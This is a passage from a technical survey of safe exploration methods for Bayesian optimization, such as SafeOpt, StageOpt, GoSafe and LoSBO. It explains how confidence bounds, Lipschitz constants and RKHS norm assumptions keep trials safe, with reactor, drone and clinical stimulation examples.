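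Now the agent tries one step of heating and measures a rise of 1.0 bar, then one dose of catalyst and measures 0.5 bar, each accurate to 0.1 bar. So θ₁ is at most 1.1 and θ₂ at most 0.6. From these two small experiments, the agent can conclude that three steps of heating with one dose of catalyst, a combination far from both, would raise the pressure by at most 3 × 1.1 + 0.6 = 3.9 bar, which is within the limit.

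But if heat and catalyst reinforce each other, say by an extra 0.5uv bar, the real rise is 3 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 5 bar. Neither small experiment could have revealed this, because each left the other feature at zero. Trying one step of each together would be a simple check, since the linear model predicts a rise of at most 1.7 bar and the real rise would be about 2.0. The check is worth doing, but it can't rule out an effect that begins only at higher temperatures.

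Amani and colleagues' agent doesn't measure harm directly. It learns about harm from its ordinary losses, assuming that the same unknown weights determine both. If that assumption is wrong, the agent could misjudge which actions are harmful.

### A direction that is always more cautious

Sometimes people know that turning one setting down can only make an experiment safer. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, call this setting a safety variable s, which runs from 0 to 1. For any choice x of the other settings,

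g(s, x) ≥ g(s′, x) whenever s ≤ s′,

and s = 0 is always safe. Their example is a drug dose, with the patient's characteristics as x. For many drugs that kill cells, toxicity rises with the dose.

If toxicity never falls as the dose rises, a safe result at one dose shows that all lower doses are safe for the same type of patient. More importantly, if toxicity also varies continuously, the agent can reach every safe combination of dose and patient type without crossing an unsafe one. It can lower the dose to 0, change the patient type and then raise the dose again.

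Monotonicity doesn't determine how far up the agent may go, so Losalka and Scarlett still need a bound on the RKHS norm. It also doesn't determine how much better the best safe setting might be. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) notes that a learner assuming only monotonicity and smoothness can't work this out from safe samples alone, so the paper's algorithm may sample slightly past the safety limit.

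An agent can also be wrong about which direction is safer. In some reactors, running too cold lets unreacted material build up and then react all at once.

### Bounded harm with slack, and resets

Work on constraints with a fallback often assumes nothing about similarity between experiments. As Liaw and Plaut observe, it relies on two other conditions. No trial can fall short of the limit by more than a known amount D, and the baseline x_b has known slack ξ:

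g(x) ≥ h − D for every x, and g(x_b) ≥ h + ξ.

If the agent runs an untested experiment with probability p and the baseline otherwise, its average safety is at least (1 − p)(h + ξ) + p(h − D). This stays at or above the required level h as long as p ≤ ξ/(ξ + D). If the baseline has 1 bar of slack (ξ) and the worst case is 19 bar over the limit (D), up to one batch in 20 can be untested on average.

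That satisfies only a limit on the *average*, since a single batch can still be 19 bar over. Little slack also makes learning slow. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a regret bound for the bandit case with one term proportional to 1/ξ and another to 1/ξ², so halving the slack ξ doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

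Many of these methods also assume resets, meaning the system can return to its starting condition after a trial. Brogat-Motte and colleagues require a starting control that ends, with high probability, in a state from which a reset is possible. How reasonable this is depends on the equipment. A simulation can be reset from any state, and a drone usually can during training, but a batch reactor can often be reset only early on, before irreversible reactions occur. Restoring a computer from a backup resets its files but doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent.

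### A mentor and a visible harm signal

An agent with a mentor can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it. To avoid asking every time, it has to reuse old answers, and Plaut and colleagues call the assumption behind this local generalization. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x and μ(x, a) the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. Then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

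The assumption is that advice for a similar situation is almost as good as advice for the current one. The algorithm doesn't need to know L. Even under this assumption, if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The mentor's policy must therefore be simple enough to learn, and the agent can be at best about as safe as the mentor.

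Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes μ, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Most methods that rely on L, B or slack instead assume that each trial returns a reading z = g(x) + noise. If a leak goes undetected, an agent using these methods records a safe result and uses it to certify similar experiments.

More feedback would make the problem much easier. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) assumes that losses are bounded and that the agent sees afterwards the loss every option would have produced. The agent's expected total shortfall against a trusted baseline then grows no faster than the square of log T, where T is the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only quadruples the bound. The feedback assumption fits investment, where everyone can see the returns on assets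 they didn't buy, but it doesn't fit a reactor, where the agent can't see the result of a batch it decided not to run.

### Comparing the assumptions

Most of these assumptions are not much use alone. L or B is useful only with a seed and a harm signal, and slack only with a limit on the worst case. A mentor's answers apply to new situations only with local generalization.

| Assumption | What it buys | Cost if false | Can people test it without unsafe experiments? |
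|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | A place to start | The very first trial may do harm | Partly, from records of past use under the same conditions |
| Lipschitz constant L | Certificates for experiments near a safe one | The agent certifies unsafe neighbours | Safe data can refute L but not confirm it |
| RKHS norm at most B | Confidence bounds that combine all results | Bounds are too narrow and violations exceed δ | Safe data can refute B but not confirm it |
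| Harm linear in known features | A few trials certify distant combinations | Errors can grow with distance, and interactions go unnoticed | Partly, by testing combinations inside the safe range |
| Monotonicity | Safety of all more cautious settings; with continuity and a safe lowest setting, no safe region is cut off | A "cautious" setting may be the dangerous one | Partly, over the settings already known to be safe |
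| Bounded harm with known slack | A fixed share of untested trials within an average limit | One trial can cost more than all the slack saved | Slack yes, by repeating the baseline; the worst case no |
| Resets | Each mistake affects only one trial | Damage carries over into later trials | After safe trials yes; after a serious failure no |
| Mentor with local generalization | Knowledge of dangerous actions without trying them | The agent repeats the mentor's errors or misapplies good advice | Partly, by asking about pairs of similar situations and comparing the answers |
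| Observed harm signal | Results that count as evidence about safety | Harmful trials enter the record as safe ones | Often, by checking the sensor against a known signal |

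## Widening the range of permitted experiments from a safe start

With a safe seed and a limit on how fast safety can change, an agent can certify as safe a few experiments that nobody has run. Running one of them produces new data, which the agent may be able to use to certify a few more. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that repeats this step while also looking for the best experiment in the range certified so far. Most later methods change only one or two parts of SafeOpt.

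### Three steps up in temperature

For example, a reactor might have a lowest working temperature of 60 °C, which operators know is safe. They also know that the gauge is never off by more than 0.3 bar and that the pressure margin changes by at most L = 0.2 bar per degree. The threshold h is 0. If a batch gives a measured margin of y, the true margin is at least y − 0.3, and the agent can certify as safe temperatures up to (y − 0.3)/0.2 degrees higher than that batch's.

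| Batch | Temperature | Measured margin | Lowest possible margin | Further degrees certified | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 °C | 3.3 bar | 3.0 bar | 15 | 75 °C |
| 2 | 75 °C | 1.9 bar | 1.6 bar | 8 | 83 °C |
| 3 | 83 °C | 1.1 bar | 0.8 bar | 4 | 87 °C |

The steps shrink because each one is proportional to the remaining margin, which shrinks as the agent approaches the limit. Here the margin falls by about 0.1 bar per degree, half the rate L allows, so each step uses up about half of the remaining margin and the next step is about half as long. If the margin keeps falling at that rate, the next steps are 2 degrees, 1 degree and so on, and the certified range approaches 91 °C without passing it. If the readings are exact, the real limit is 94 °C, so the allowance for gauge error keeps the certified range three degrees below it.

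When the margin falls at a steady rate s, each step is 1 − s/L times as long as the one before, so a very cautious (large) value of L slows expansion. The agent needs 5 batches to cover 95% of the range it can ever certify when L = 0.2, and 29 when L = 1.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next experiment

SafeOpt uses confidence bounds from a Gaussian process instead of a fixed gauge error, so every past result helps tighten the bounds. In the original algorithm, the agent tries to maximize f and must never let the same f fall below h. The formulas here treat yield f and safety g separately, as later versions do, and setting g = f gives the original.

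Let D be a finite list of possible experiments. In each round t, the agent does the following:

1. It computes lower and upper bounds on safety, ℓ_g(x) and u_g(x), and on yield, ℓ_f(x) and u_f(x). If an old bound is tighter than the new one, it keeps the old one.
2. It certifies the safe set:
 S_t = all x′ in D for which some x in S_{t−1} has ℓ_g(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. It finds the possible optima:
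 M_t = all x in S_t for which u_f(x) is at least the highest ℓ_f in S_t.
4. It finds the expanders, which are safe experiments whose results could certify new ones:
 G_t = all x in S_t for which some x′ outside S_t has u_g(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
5. It runs the experiment in M_t or G_t with the widest interval between its bounds.
6. It adds the result to the data and starts again.

The test for expanders is the same as the test for safety, except that it uses the upper bound. This makes the agent optimistic about what might be worth learning, though it remains pessimistic about what it may run. The optimism does no harm here because every expander is already in the safe set.

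After the first batch in the reactor, the margin at 75 °C could be anywhere between 0 and 6.6 bar. If it turned out to be 6.6 bar, the agent could certify another 33 degrees as safe, so 75 °C is an expander. At 62 °C the margin must lie between 2.6 and 4.0 bar, so the agent would learn much less from a batch there. This is why the agent went straight to the edge of its range each time.

A simpler rule would be to pick the point in the safe set with the highest upper bound on yield. But if the yield peaks at 70 °C, dips, and then reaches a higher peak at 88 °C, an agent using this rule may settle at 70 °C and never expand the safe set far enough to find the second peak. Sui and colleagues compared the two rules on 100 random functions, with 100 safe starting points per function and 100 trials per run. SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value, because the simpler rule sometimes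 left unpromising points at the edge of the safe set untested. Sampling with a third rule, which had no safety restriction, found even higher values but also tested points below the threshold.

SafeOpt had only a small advantage over the simpler rule on real data. One test used film ratings from 943 people, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For a viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all met the threshold, while the unrestricted rule's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. SafeOpt reached only slightly more films than the simpler rule. The two rules also performed similarly on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. Deliberate expansion is therefore most useful when the agent has to run poor experiments to reach good ones.

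### What SafeOpt finds, and how soon

No safe agent can be sure of finding the best experiment in the whole of D, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best one it could reach. Suppose the agent can learn g to within an error of ε. From a safe set S, one step of expansion can then reach

R_ε(S) = S, plus all x for which some x′ in S has g(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h.

Repeating this step from the seed S₀ until it adds nothing gives the reachable set, R̄_ε(S₀). Let f*_ε be the highest value of f in that set.

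The theorem assumes that the seed is safe, L is correct, the RKHS norm is within its stated bound, the noise is bounded and averages zero, and the confidence bounds are wide enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following then hold:

- Every trial is safe: g(x_t) ≥ h for all t.
- From trial t* onwards, the certified experiment with the highest lower bound on f has a true value of at least f*_ε − ε.

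Here t* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

t* / (β²γ) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²).

|R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of experiments the agent could reach if it could measure g perfectly, σ is the noise level, and β is the multiplier that sets the width of the bounds. γ is the most information that t* results could provide about the unknown function. Both β and γ depend on t*.

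Safety follows by the same induction as for any Lipschitz certificate. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give the proof of the speed limit in detail, for a version with several constraints. Its main steps are:

1. While the safe set stays the same, no experiment can join M_t or G_t. The agent keeps testing the one with the widest interval, so after n trials no interval in either set is wider than about √(C₁β²γ/n).
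2. After n = C₁β²γ/ε² trials, every interval in both sets is therefore at most ε wide.
3. If the agent could still reach a new experiment, one of its expanders would now have a high enough lower bound to certify it. So either the safe set has grown or there is nothing left to reach.
4. Each expansion adds at least one experiment, so there are at most |R̄₀(S₀)| expansions. One more period of n trials is enough to find the best experiment in the final set. Multiplying n by |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 gives the formula.

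This is a worst case, in which the safe set grows by one experiment at a time. Suppose 31 temperatures are reachable, and the noise level and the desired accuracy are both a tenth of the model's initial standard deviation. The right-hand side is then about 5,500. Even with optimistic values of β = 2 and γ = 5, t* is about 110,000 batches. The theorem shows that the search eventually succeeds, but it's no use for planning how long a project will take, since robots have got good results in tens or hundreds of trials.

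The comparison with f*_ε also weakens the guarantee, because the agent may be unable to reach a better safe range. Suppose the reactor is unsafe from 94 to 110 °C but safe again from 110 to 130 °C. With temperature as the only input, an agent that starts at 60 °C can't reach the upper range, because any certificate that extended to 110 °C from below would also cover the unsafe temperatures in between. An agent that starts at 120 °C can't reach the lower range for the same reason. Both agents satisfy the theorem, although one may end up with a far better process.

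A second input, such as the catalyst dose, may provide a way round, as a known "more cautious" direction does.

Expansion can also use up trials without finding anything useful. SafeOpt tests an expander because it could enlarge the safe set, even if yield has been falling steadily in that direction. In the reactor, the agent would run the fourth batch at 87 °C, which could add only a few degrees to the safe range, even if yield had been dropping since 70 °C. The agent could avoid some of these trials by skipping an expander when the upper bound on yield, at every setting the expander could certify as safe, is lower than a yield the agent has already secured.

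### Several limits at once

A reactor usually has more than one limit, perhaps on pressure, coolant temperature and the concentration of some by-product. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeOpt-MC, for "multiple constraints". Each limit i has its own safety function g_i, and the agent certifies x′ only if, for every i, some experiment x in the current safe set has

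ℓ_i(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

where each g_i is measured so that its threshold is 0. Different limits can rely on different past experiments. A batch at 75 °C might show that 80 °C is safe for pressure, while another at 83 °C shows that it is safe for the coolant. The same δ covers all the limits together.

The agent then runs the possible optimum or expander with the widest interval for any of the functions. Some widths are in bars and others in percentage points, so the choice of units can affect which experiment it runs. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by the model's standard deviation for that function before any data.

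A practical version also drops the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to specify, and certifies as safe any experiment whose lower bounds under the Gaussian process are above the thresholds. The safety proof still holds, but it becomes difficult to prove that the agent will explore everything it can reach.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, had already used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The later work with SafeOpt-MC used a commercial drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and adjusted two controller settings at a time. In the first experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways within five seconds. The only constraint was that performance could not fall much below that of the initial settings. The researchers deliberately chose a range of possible settings that included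 some that would certainly cause a crash. Over 30 trials, the algorithm found a much faster and smoother controller, and performance never fell below the limit.

The second experiment used a different type of controller, measured performance by tracking error, and again set a limit only on performance. The algorithm moved towards more aggressive settings, which kept the error low but amplified measurement noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. The mathematics was sound, but a safety proof covers only the kinds of harm that the safety functions measure, and here they measured only tracking error. After the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, the algorithm stopped expanding before it reached dangerous settings.

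In the last experiments, the drone flew around a circle with a radius of one metre, with limits on both tracking error and rotation. The researchers started at 1 metre per second and treated speed as a "context", a known condition that affects the results but is not itself tuned. They used the model and the results from lower speeds to certify settings for slightly higher ones. The drone safely reached 1.8 metres per second, above which it could no longer meet the tracking limit. The best settings were gentler at high speed, so keeping the best low-speed settings would have been unsafe.

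The same method could help a reactor whose feedstock varies between deliveries. Its guarantee holds only if every context that comes up has at least one certified setting. If a context has none, the agent has to stop and ask an expert.

These flights are good evidence that the method is practical, but weaker evidence for a particular failure probability. If the 30 trials in the first experiment were independent, seeing no violations would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a violation probability of nearly 10% per trial. That experiment used a fixed β, as most applications do, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

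### Expanding first and optimizing afterwards

SafeOpt alternates between expanding the safe set and looking for the best experiment. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which separates these into two stages. In the first stage, it tests only expanders, always choosing the one whose safety is most uncertain. When the safe set stops growing, StageOpt switches to ordinary optimistic optimization within that set.

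The agent then never has to compare uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about performance, which avoids the problem with units. The two stages can also use different measurements. In a clinical trial, doctors could ask a patient only about comfort during the first stage and measure the benefit later. The theorem for the expansion stage is almost the same as SafeOpt's, and the theorem for the optimization stage gives an upper bound on how many further trials the agent needs to get close to the best experiment in the expanded set.

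In simulations with up to three safety functions, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good experiments sooner. One simulation also included constrained expected improvement, a common method that weights each option by its probability of meeting the safety limit. To make it comparably safe over 100 trials, the researchers allowed it only a 0.1% chance of a violation per trial. This cap was so strict that the method failed to find the best option.

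The researchers also used StageOpt to choose electrical stimulation patterns for a patient paralysed in all four limbs. An implant with 32 electrodes stimulated the spinal cord while the patient tried to grip, and a bad pattern could cause pain or set back recovery. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm chose no unsafe pattern. If those trials were independent, this would rule out a violation rate above about 0.5% per trial. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and from around trial 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen.

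There was only one patient, though, and the method assumes that the response to each pattern stays the same throughout. If the patient's grip was recovering anyway over the ten weeks, that recovery may explain some of the later improvement.

Mapping the safe region in the first stage can take many experiments. It took hundreds in this trial, and much of that work would have been unnecessary if the best pattern had been close to the starting point. StageOpt makes most sense when the agent will use the safe region for a long time, or when people want to know its extent for other reasons.

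### Reaching a separate safe region

In SafeOpt, the agent chooses an experiment's settings and can't interrupt it before the outcome, which is either safe or unsafe. But many real experiments take time, and the agent can watch them and step in. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses such interventions to find safe regions that SafeOpt can't reach.

The algorithm works with pairs, each made up of a controller setting and the state in which the system starts. It has three stages:

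1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it can't expand or improve any further.
2. It starts from other states as well, and learns which settings are safe from which states. This gives it a collection of backup controllers and a map of the states from which each one works.
3. It tries settings anywhere in the range, including ones it can't certify. If the system reaches the edge of the mapped states, the algorithm switches to a backup controller. If the trial finishes without a switch, the new setting joins the safe set, and the algorithm returns to the first stage to explore around it.

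GoSafe has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt. It can also find the best controller setting overall, but only if that setting keeps the system within states from which a known backup works. If the best setting takes the system outside those states, even briefly, GoSafe will interrupt it every time.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motorized rotating arm has to keep upright. The algorithm adjusted two settings. It spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second, then began the global search. Most of the global search trials ended early because the backup controller took over, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region. The best controller there was slightly better than the best in the first region, and the pole never fell in several complete runs. Constrained expected improvement found a similar controller after 28 trials in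 one run and 18 in another, but had 10 and 7 failures, respectively.

GoSafe needed more than 120 trials for a small improvement. It is worth running that many trials only if failures are very harmful or the second region is much better.

The method also depends on harm developing slowly enough to be prevented. In the reactor, the backup might be full cooling, and the second stage would find the temperatures and pressures from which cooling can still stop a runaway reaction. The agent must switch to the backup before the reactor leaves that range, allowing for the gaps between sensor readings. If pressure can rise by 0.5 bar per second and the gauge reports every two seconds, the agent must switch at least 1 bar before the limit. For harm that happens all at once, such as breaking a seal, GoSafe offers no advantage over SafeOpt.

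### Experiments with many inputs

The original SafeOpt checks every experiment in a finite list. With 20 possible values per input, two inputs give 400 combinations and six give 64 million. Much of the computation goes into finding expanders, the experiments whose results could show that others are safe. When the algorithm certifies experiments with the Gaussian process alone, it has to update the model for each candidate as if the best plausible result had occurred, then check whether anything new would become safe.

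*Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) replaces this exhaustive check with a series of smaller optimization problems. To solve each one, the computer compares a few points around its current best guess, moves to a better point if there is one, and otherwise compares points closer to it. An earlier method used a particle swarm, in which many candidate points move through the range together, but it needed extra adjustments to work well. In a test with two inputs and a permitted region with a hole in it, the new method kept all its trials within the limits. Zagorowska and colleagues also used it to tune three controller settings of a motor-driven axis.

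Faster computation shortens the time each decision takes, but it doesn't reduce the number of real experiments the agent needs to learn about a large space. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that it is hard to specify a suitable Gaussian process for many inputs. They mention two possible remedies from ordinary Bayesian optimization: searching only a few combinations of inputs that matter most, and building known structure into the kernel. Both could greatly reduce the number of trials. In safe optimization, however, a mistake about which inputs matter can do more than waste trials, because an input left out of the model could be the one that causes harm.

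### What safety costs in regret

SafeOpt's theorem is about the quality of the final answer. It puts no limit on how much yield the agent loses along the way, which matters if the reactor is producing something people need. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, derived the first sublinear regret bounds for this kind of problem. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, first runs T′ random experiments from the seed. After that, it always picks the certified experiment with the highest upper bound on performance. With high probability, its regret is at most

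R(T) ≤ V · T′ + √(C₁ T β² γ),

where V is the largest difference in performance between any two experiments. The second term is the usual bound for optimistic optimization without a safety limit, so V · T′ is the extra cost of exploring safely. If yields differ by at most 20 percentage points and the first phase takes 50 batches, that cost is at most 1,000 points, or as much product as 12.5 batches at an 80% yield.

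When the safety function is linear or polynomial, T′ grows only with the logarithm of T, while the other term grows at least as fast as √T. The safety requirement therefore accounts for only a small part of the total in a long run, though it can easily account for most of it in a short one.

Here too the constants are far too large to use directly. Amani and colleagues ran simulations of 500 rounds with 100 possible actions. With the accuracy and noise level they chose, their formula would require at least 70,000 rounds of exploration before the second phase. They instead ended the first phase once the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest.

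SGP-UCB's regret is measured against the best experiment anywhere that is safe by at least ε. This is a more demanding target than SafeOpt's because it may include experiments that SafeOpt could never reach from the same seed. The seed must therefore be varied enough to reveal the whole safety function. The number of safe experiments this takes grows only in proportion to the number of inputs for a linear function, but exponentially for the smooth kernel in the reactor examples.

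In the simulations, performance depended heavily on the size of the seed. With a large seed, SGP-UCB had lower regret than both StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC, which could not always reach the best action. With a small seed, SGP-UCB did badly because random trials within the seed revealed too little about the rest of the range. StageOpt did better on average with seeds of intermediate size. A version of SGP-UCB with no first phase had almost linear regret in every case, since it never expanded the safe set properly. An agent can often skip much of the slow expansion if operators already have safe records from many different conditions, but it needs to search for expanders deliberately if they have only one trusted setting.

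## Setting the safety margin and finding out whether it is valid

SafeOpt keeps every trial safe only if the true safety function stays inside the agent's confidence bounds for the whole run. The agent may certify unsafe experiments if the bounds are too narrow, and it may have no experiments it can run if they are too wide. The agent can calculate part of the width from its data, but somebody has to assume the rest.

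### How wide the bounds must be

The bounds at experiment x are μ(x) ± β·σ(x), where μ is the model's best guess and σ its standard deviation. Fiedler and colleagues use a formula for β that a computer can evaluate after every trial:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

| Term | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| B | Upper limit on the RKHS norm, the roughness of the unknown function | Somebody assumes it |
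| R | Size of the measurement noise | Tests of the instrument, or an assumption |
| λ | Noise variance used in the Gaussian process | The builder chooses it |
| ln det(I + K/λ) | Information gathered so far; K lists the similarity of every pair of past experiments, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant | The computer calculates it |
| δ | Permitted chance that the bounds fail at any point in the run | The builder chooses it |

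Suppose that for the reactor B = 5, the gauge noise R is 0.1 bar, λ = R² = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. After one batch, the information term is ln 101, or 4.6, and β is 5 + √(4.6 + 9.2) = 8.7. Two more batches at the same temperature raise β only to 8.9, because they add little information. If the three batches were instead run at 80, 110 and 140 °C, β would be 9.8. Although β grows as results come in, σ shrinks, so a larger β doesn't mean the agent knows less.

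Here too, reducing δ widens the bounds only slightly. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.00005 raises √(2 ln(1/δ)) from 3.0 to 4.5. After one batch in the reactor, this raises β from 8.7 to 9.9 and makes the bounds 14% wider.

But δ covers only bad luck with the noise. If the whole run were repeated many times on the same reactor, with the same pressure curve and only the gauge errors changing, the bounds would fail in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. If the curve is rougher than B allows, this guarantee no longer applies, whatever δ is. A tiny δ might still happen to make the bounds wide enough, but the builder would have to know the true norm to work out how tiny. If the true norm were 10 instead of 5, for example, getting the same β would take a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

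### What happened when researchers tested the margin

Most applications use a fixed β instead of a calculated one, because older versions of the formula gave such wide bounds that the agent often couldn't explore. Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences in two ways.

The first test checked only the bounds. The researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and created 10,000 sets of noisy data for each, with 100 measurements per set. They checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the model's best guess. On average, part of the function fell outside these bounds in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average, so the bounds must have held almost always for some functions and failed almost always for others.

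A bound can fail in a place the agent never visits, so the second test ran the algorithms themselves. It used 100 functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each, and δ was 0.01 wherever the formula applied. Performance means how far the final recommendation rose above the safety threshold, as a share of the largest possible rise.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Performance |
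|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function separately, so the averages are misleading here. With B = 2.5, the average of 0.86% is below the 1% limit, but individual functions can still exceed it. Someone with a single reactor has only one pressure curve and gets no benefit from the other 99 functions being easier.

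The correct norm kept the runs safe, but nearly a third of them never started exploring, which helps explain why people choose a smaller β. A smaller β can work well when the builder can adjust it after a few harmless failures, but SafeOpt is meant to solve a different problem. When the first violation could destroy the reactor, β has to be right from the first trial.

### Why the norm is hard to bound

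Nobody has yet found a way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues show why by examining the main descriptions of the norm.

Some descriptions build up the norm from the function's values at finitely many points. In practice, these can give only lower limits on the norm, and they need exact values, whereas the agent has noisy ones. For many common kernels, the norm is also a kind of energy that is larger for functions with rapid wiggles. An engineer may be confident that the pressure curve has none, but calculating the energy requires the whole curve. Another description writes the norm as a weighted sum over basic shapes determined by the kernel. It is useful for proving theorems, but to calculate the norm this way, an engineer would need to know how much of each shape the unknown curve contains.

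Most other kernel methods avoid this difficulty because their theory only requires the norm to be finite, and their algorithms never use its value. With SafeOpt, the user has to enter a number for the norm in the formula before the algorithm starts.

Choosing a very high number doesn't solve the problem either. In the table, using twice the correct norm more than doubled the share of runs that never started. In a small example from Tokmak and colleagues, the algorithm couldn't certify any experiment when the guess was five times the true norm. And nobody can tell whether a guess of 20 is cautious or reckless without knowing what norms are typical.

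### Certifying experiments without the norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose deciding safety without the norm. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), uses the reactor agent's rule, y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, which requires only a Lipschitz constant L and a maximum measurement error E. The safety proof is the usual induction for Lipschitz certificates, with y − E as the lower bound on each tested experiment's safety.

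LoSBO's safety proof doesn't depend on β or the kernel. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose which of the permitted experiments to run next. A poor choice of β can waste trials but can't make them unsafe, so the builder can adjust it during the run. The proof also holds if the maximum error differs between experiments or is larger in one direction than the other.

Measurement error can cause false alarms. Suppose a batch is barely within the pressure limit and the gauge understates the margin by 0.3 bar. The reading then shows a violation that never happened, which might trigger an emergency stop. To avoid this, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting the maximum error E to twice its real value, though this slows expansion.

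LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore everything it can reach. SafeOpt's proof relies on the agent retesting an expander until its bounds are narrow enough to certify something new. In LoSBO, retesting can make the model's bounds on an expander very narrow while hardly changing the certificate, because the rule subtracts the full E from every reading. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some unusual functions, though they never saw this in their tests.

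The simple rule also helps when an experiment has many inputs. It treats a ball of experiments around each result as safe, so a computer can search each ball separately without checking every point on a grid. In tests with one input, a version built this way performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the valid formula. The researchers also ran it on problems with six and ten inputs.

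LoSBO's results in the table depend on a value of L that the researchers found by scanning the whole test function and adding 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown reactor. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Their criticism is fair, but a chemist who expects a second reaction to begin at around 85 °C at least has good reason to reject a limit of 0.2 bar per degree there.

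### Estimating the norm from data

The alternative is to keep the norm and estimate it during the run. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) trains a neural network to predict the norm from the norm of the model's current best guess and how densely the agent has sampled. The algorithm then generates thousands of random functions that agree with the data so far, and raises the prediction if it is below these functions' average norm plus an allowance for sampling error.

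In an example with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to exceed 5.71 with five measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The agent therefore starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as it takes more measurements. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. This assumption can fail if the true function is very rough, the measurements are few and the random functions are too smooth. The paper proves a bound on the norm under that assumption, but leaves a proof of safety for later work.

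The later method by Tokmak and colleagues does have a safety proof. It also generates random functions that fit the data, but ranks them by norm instead of averaging them. With 1,000 functions and the paper's settings, it can discard nearly 80 of those with the highest norms and use the highest remaining norm as B. If the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones, then, with 99% confidence, B has at least a 90% chance of being high enough.

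That 90% becomes part of the safety guarantee. With δ = 0.01, the probability that the whole run is safe is at least 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, so the proof allows about 11% of runs to fail, rather than the 1% a builder would expect from δ alone.

The method did better than this in tests, underestimating the norm for only two of 200 functions. But the researchers had also built those functions from random components, so the result is weak evidence about a pressure curve that comes from chemistry. In simulated control tasks, the method stayed safe where SafeOpt with a low norm often broke the limits, for instance by crashing a lunar lander. It also made 30 safe trials on a real pendulum. The method seems clearly better than choosing B by an arbitrary guess.

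Wenzel and colleagues' extrapolation method starts from the norm of the smoothest curve through a set of exact measurements. This norm rises towards the true norm as the measurements become denser. For test functions with known norms, the estimated upper limits were within about 0.5% of the true values, although one was very slightly too low.

These estimates used up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two. The method needs exact measurements and safe access to the whole range. Wenzel and colleagues also applied it to a stirred-tank reactor, where they had both because they sampled the output of the reactor's controller, which a computer can calculate for any state without running the reactor. An agent that could safely measure the pressure margin at 513 temperatures would already know most of what it needed to find out.

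The experiments used to estimate a norm must already be safe, as with a Lipschitz constant, so the data come only from the safe region, which may not be typical of the whole function. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be roughest where they are unsafe. Their example is a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999 the system slowly settles, and with 1.0001 the distance grows exponentially.

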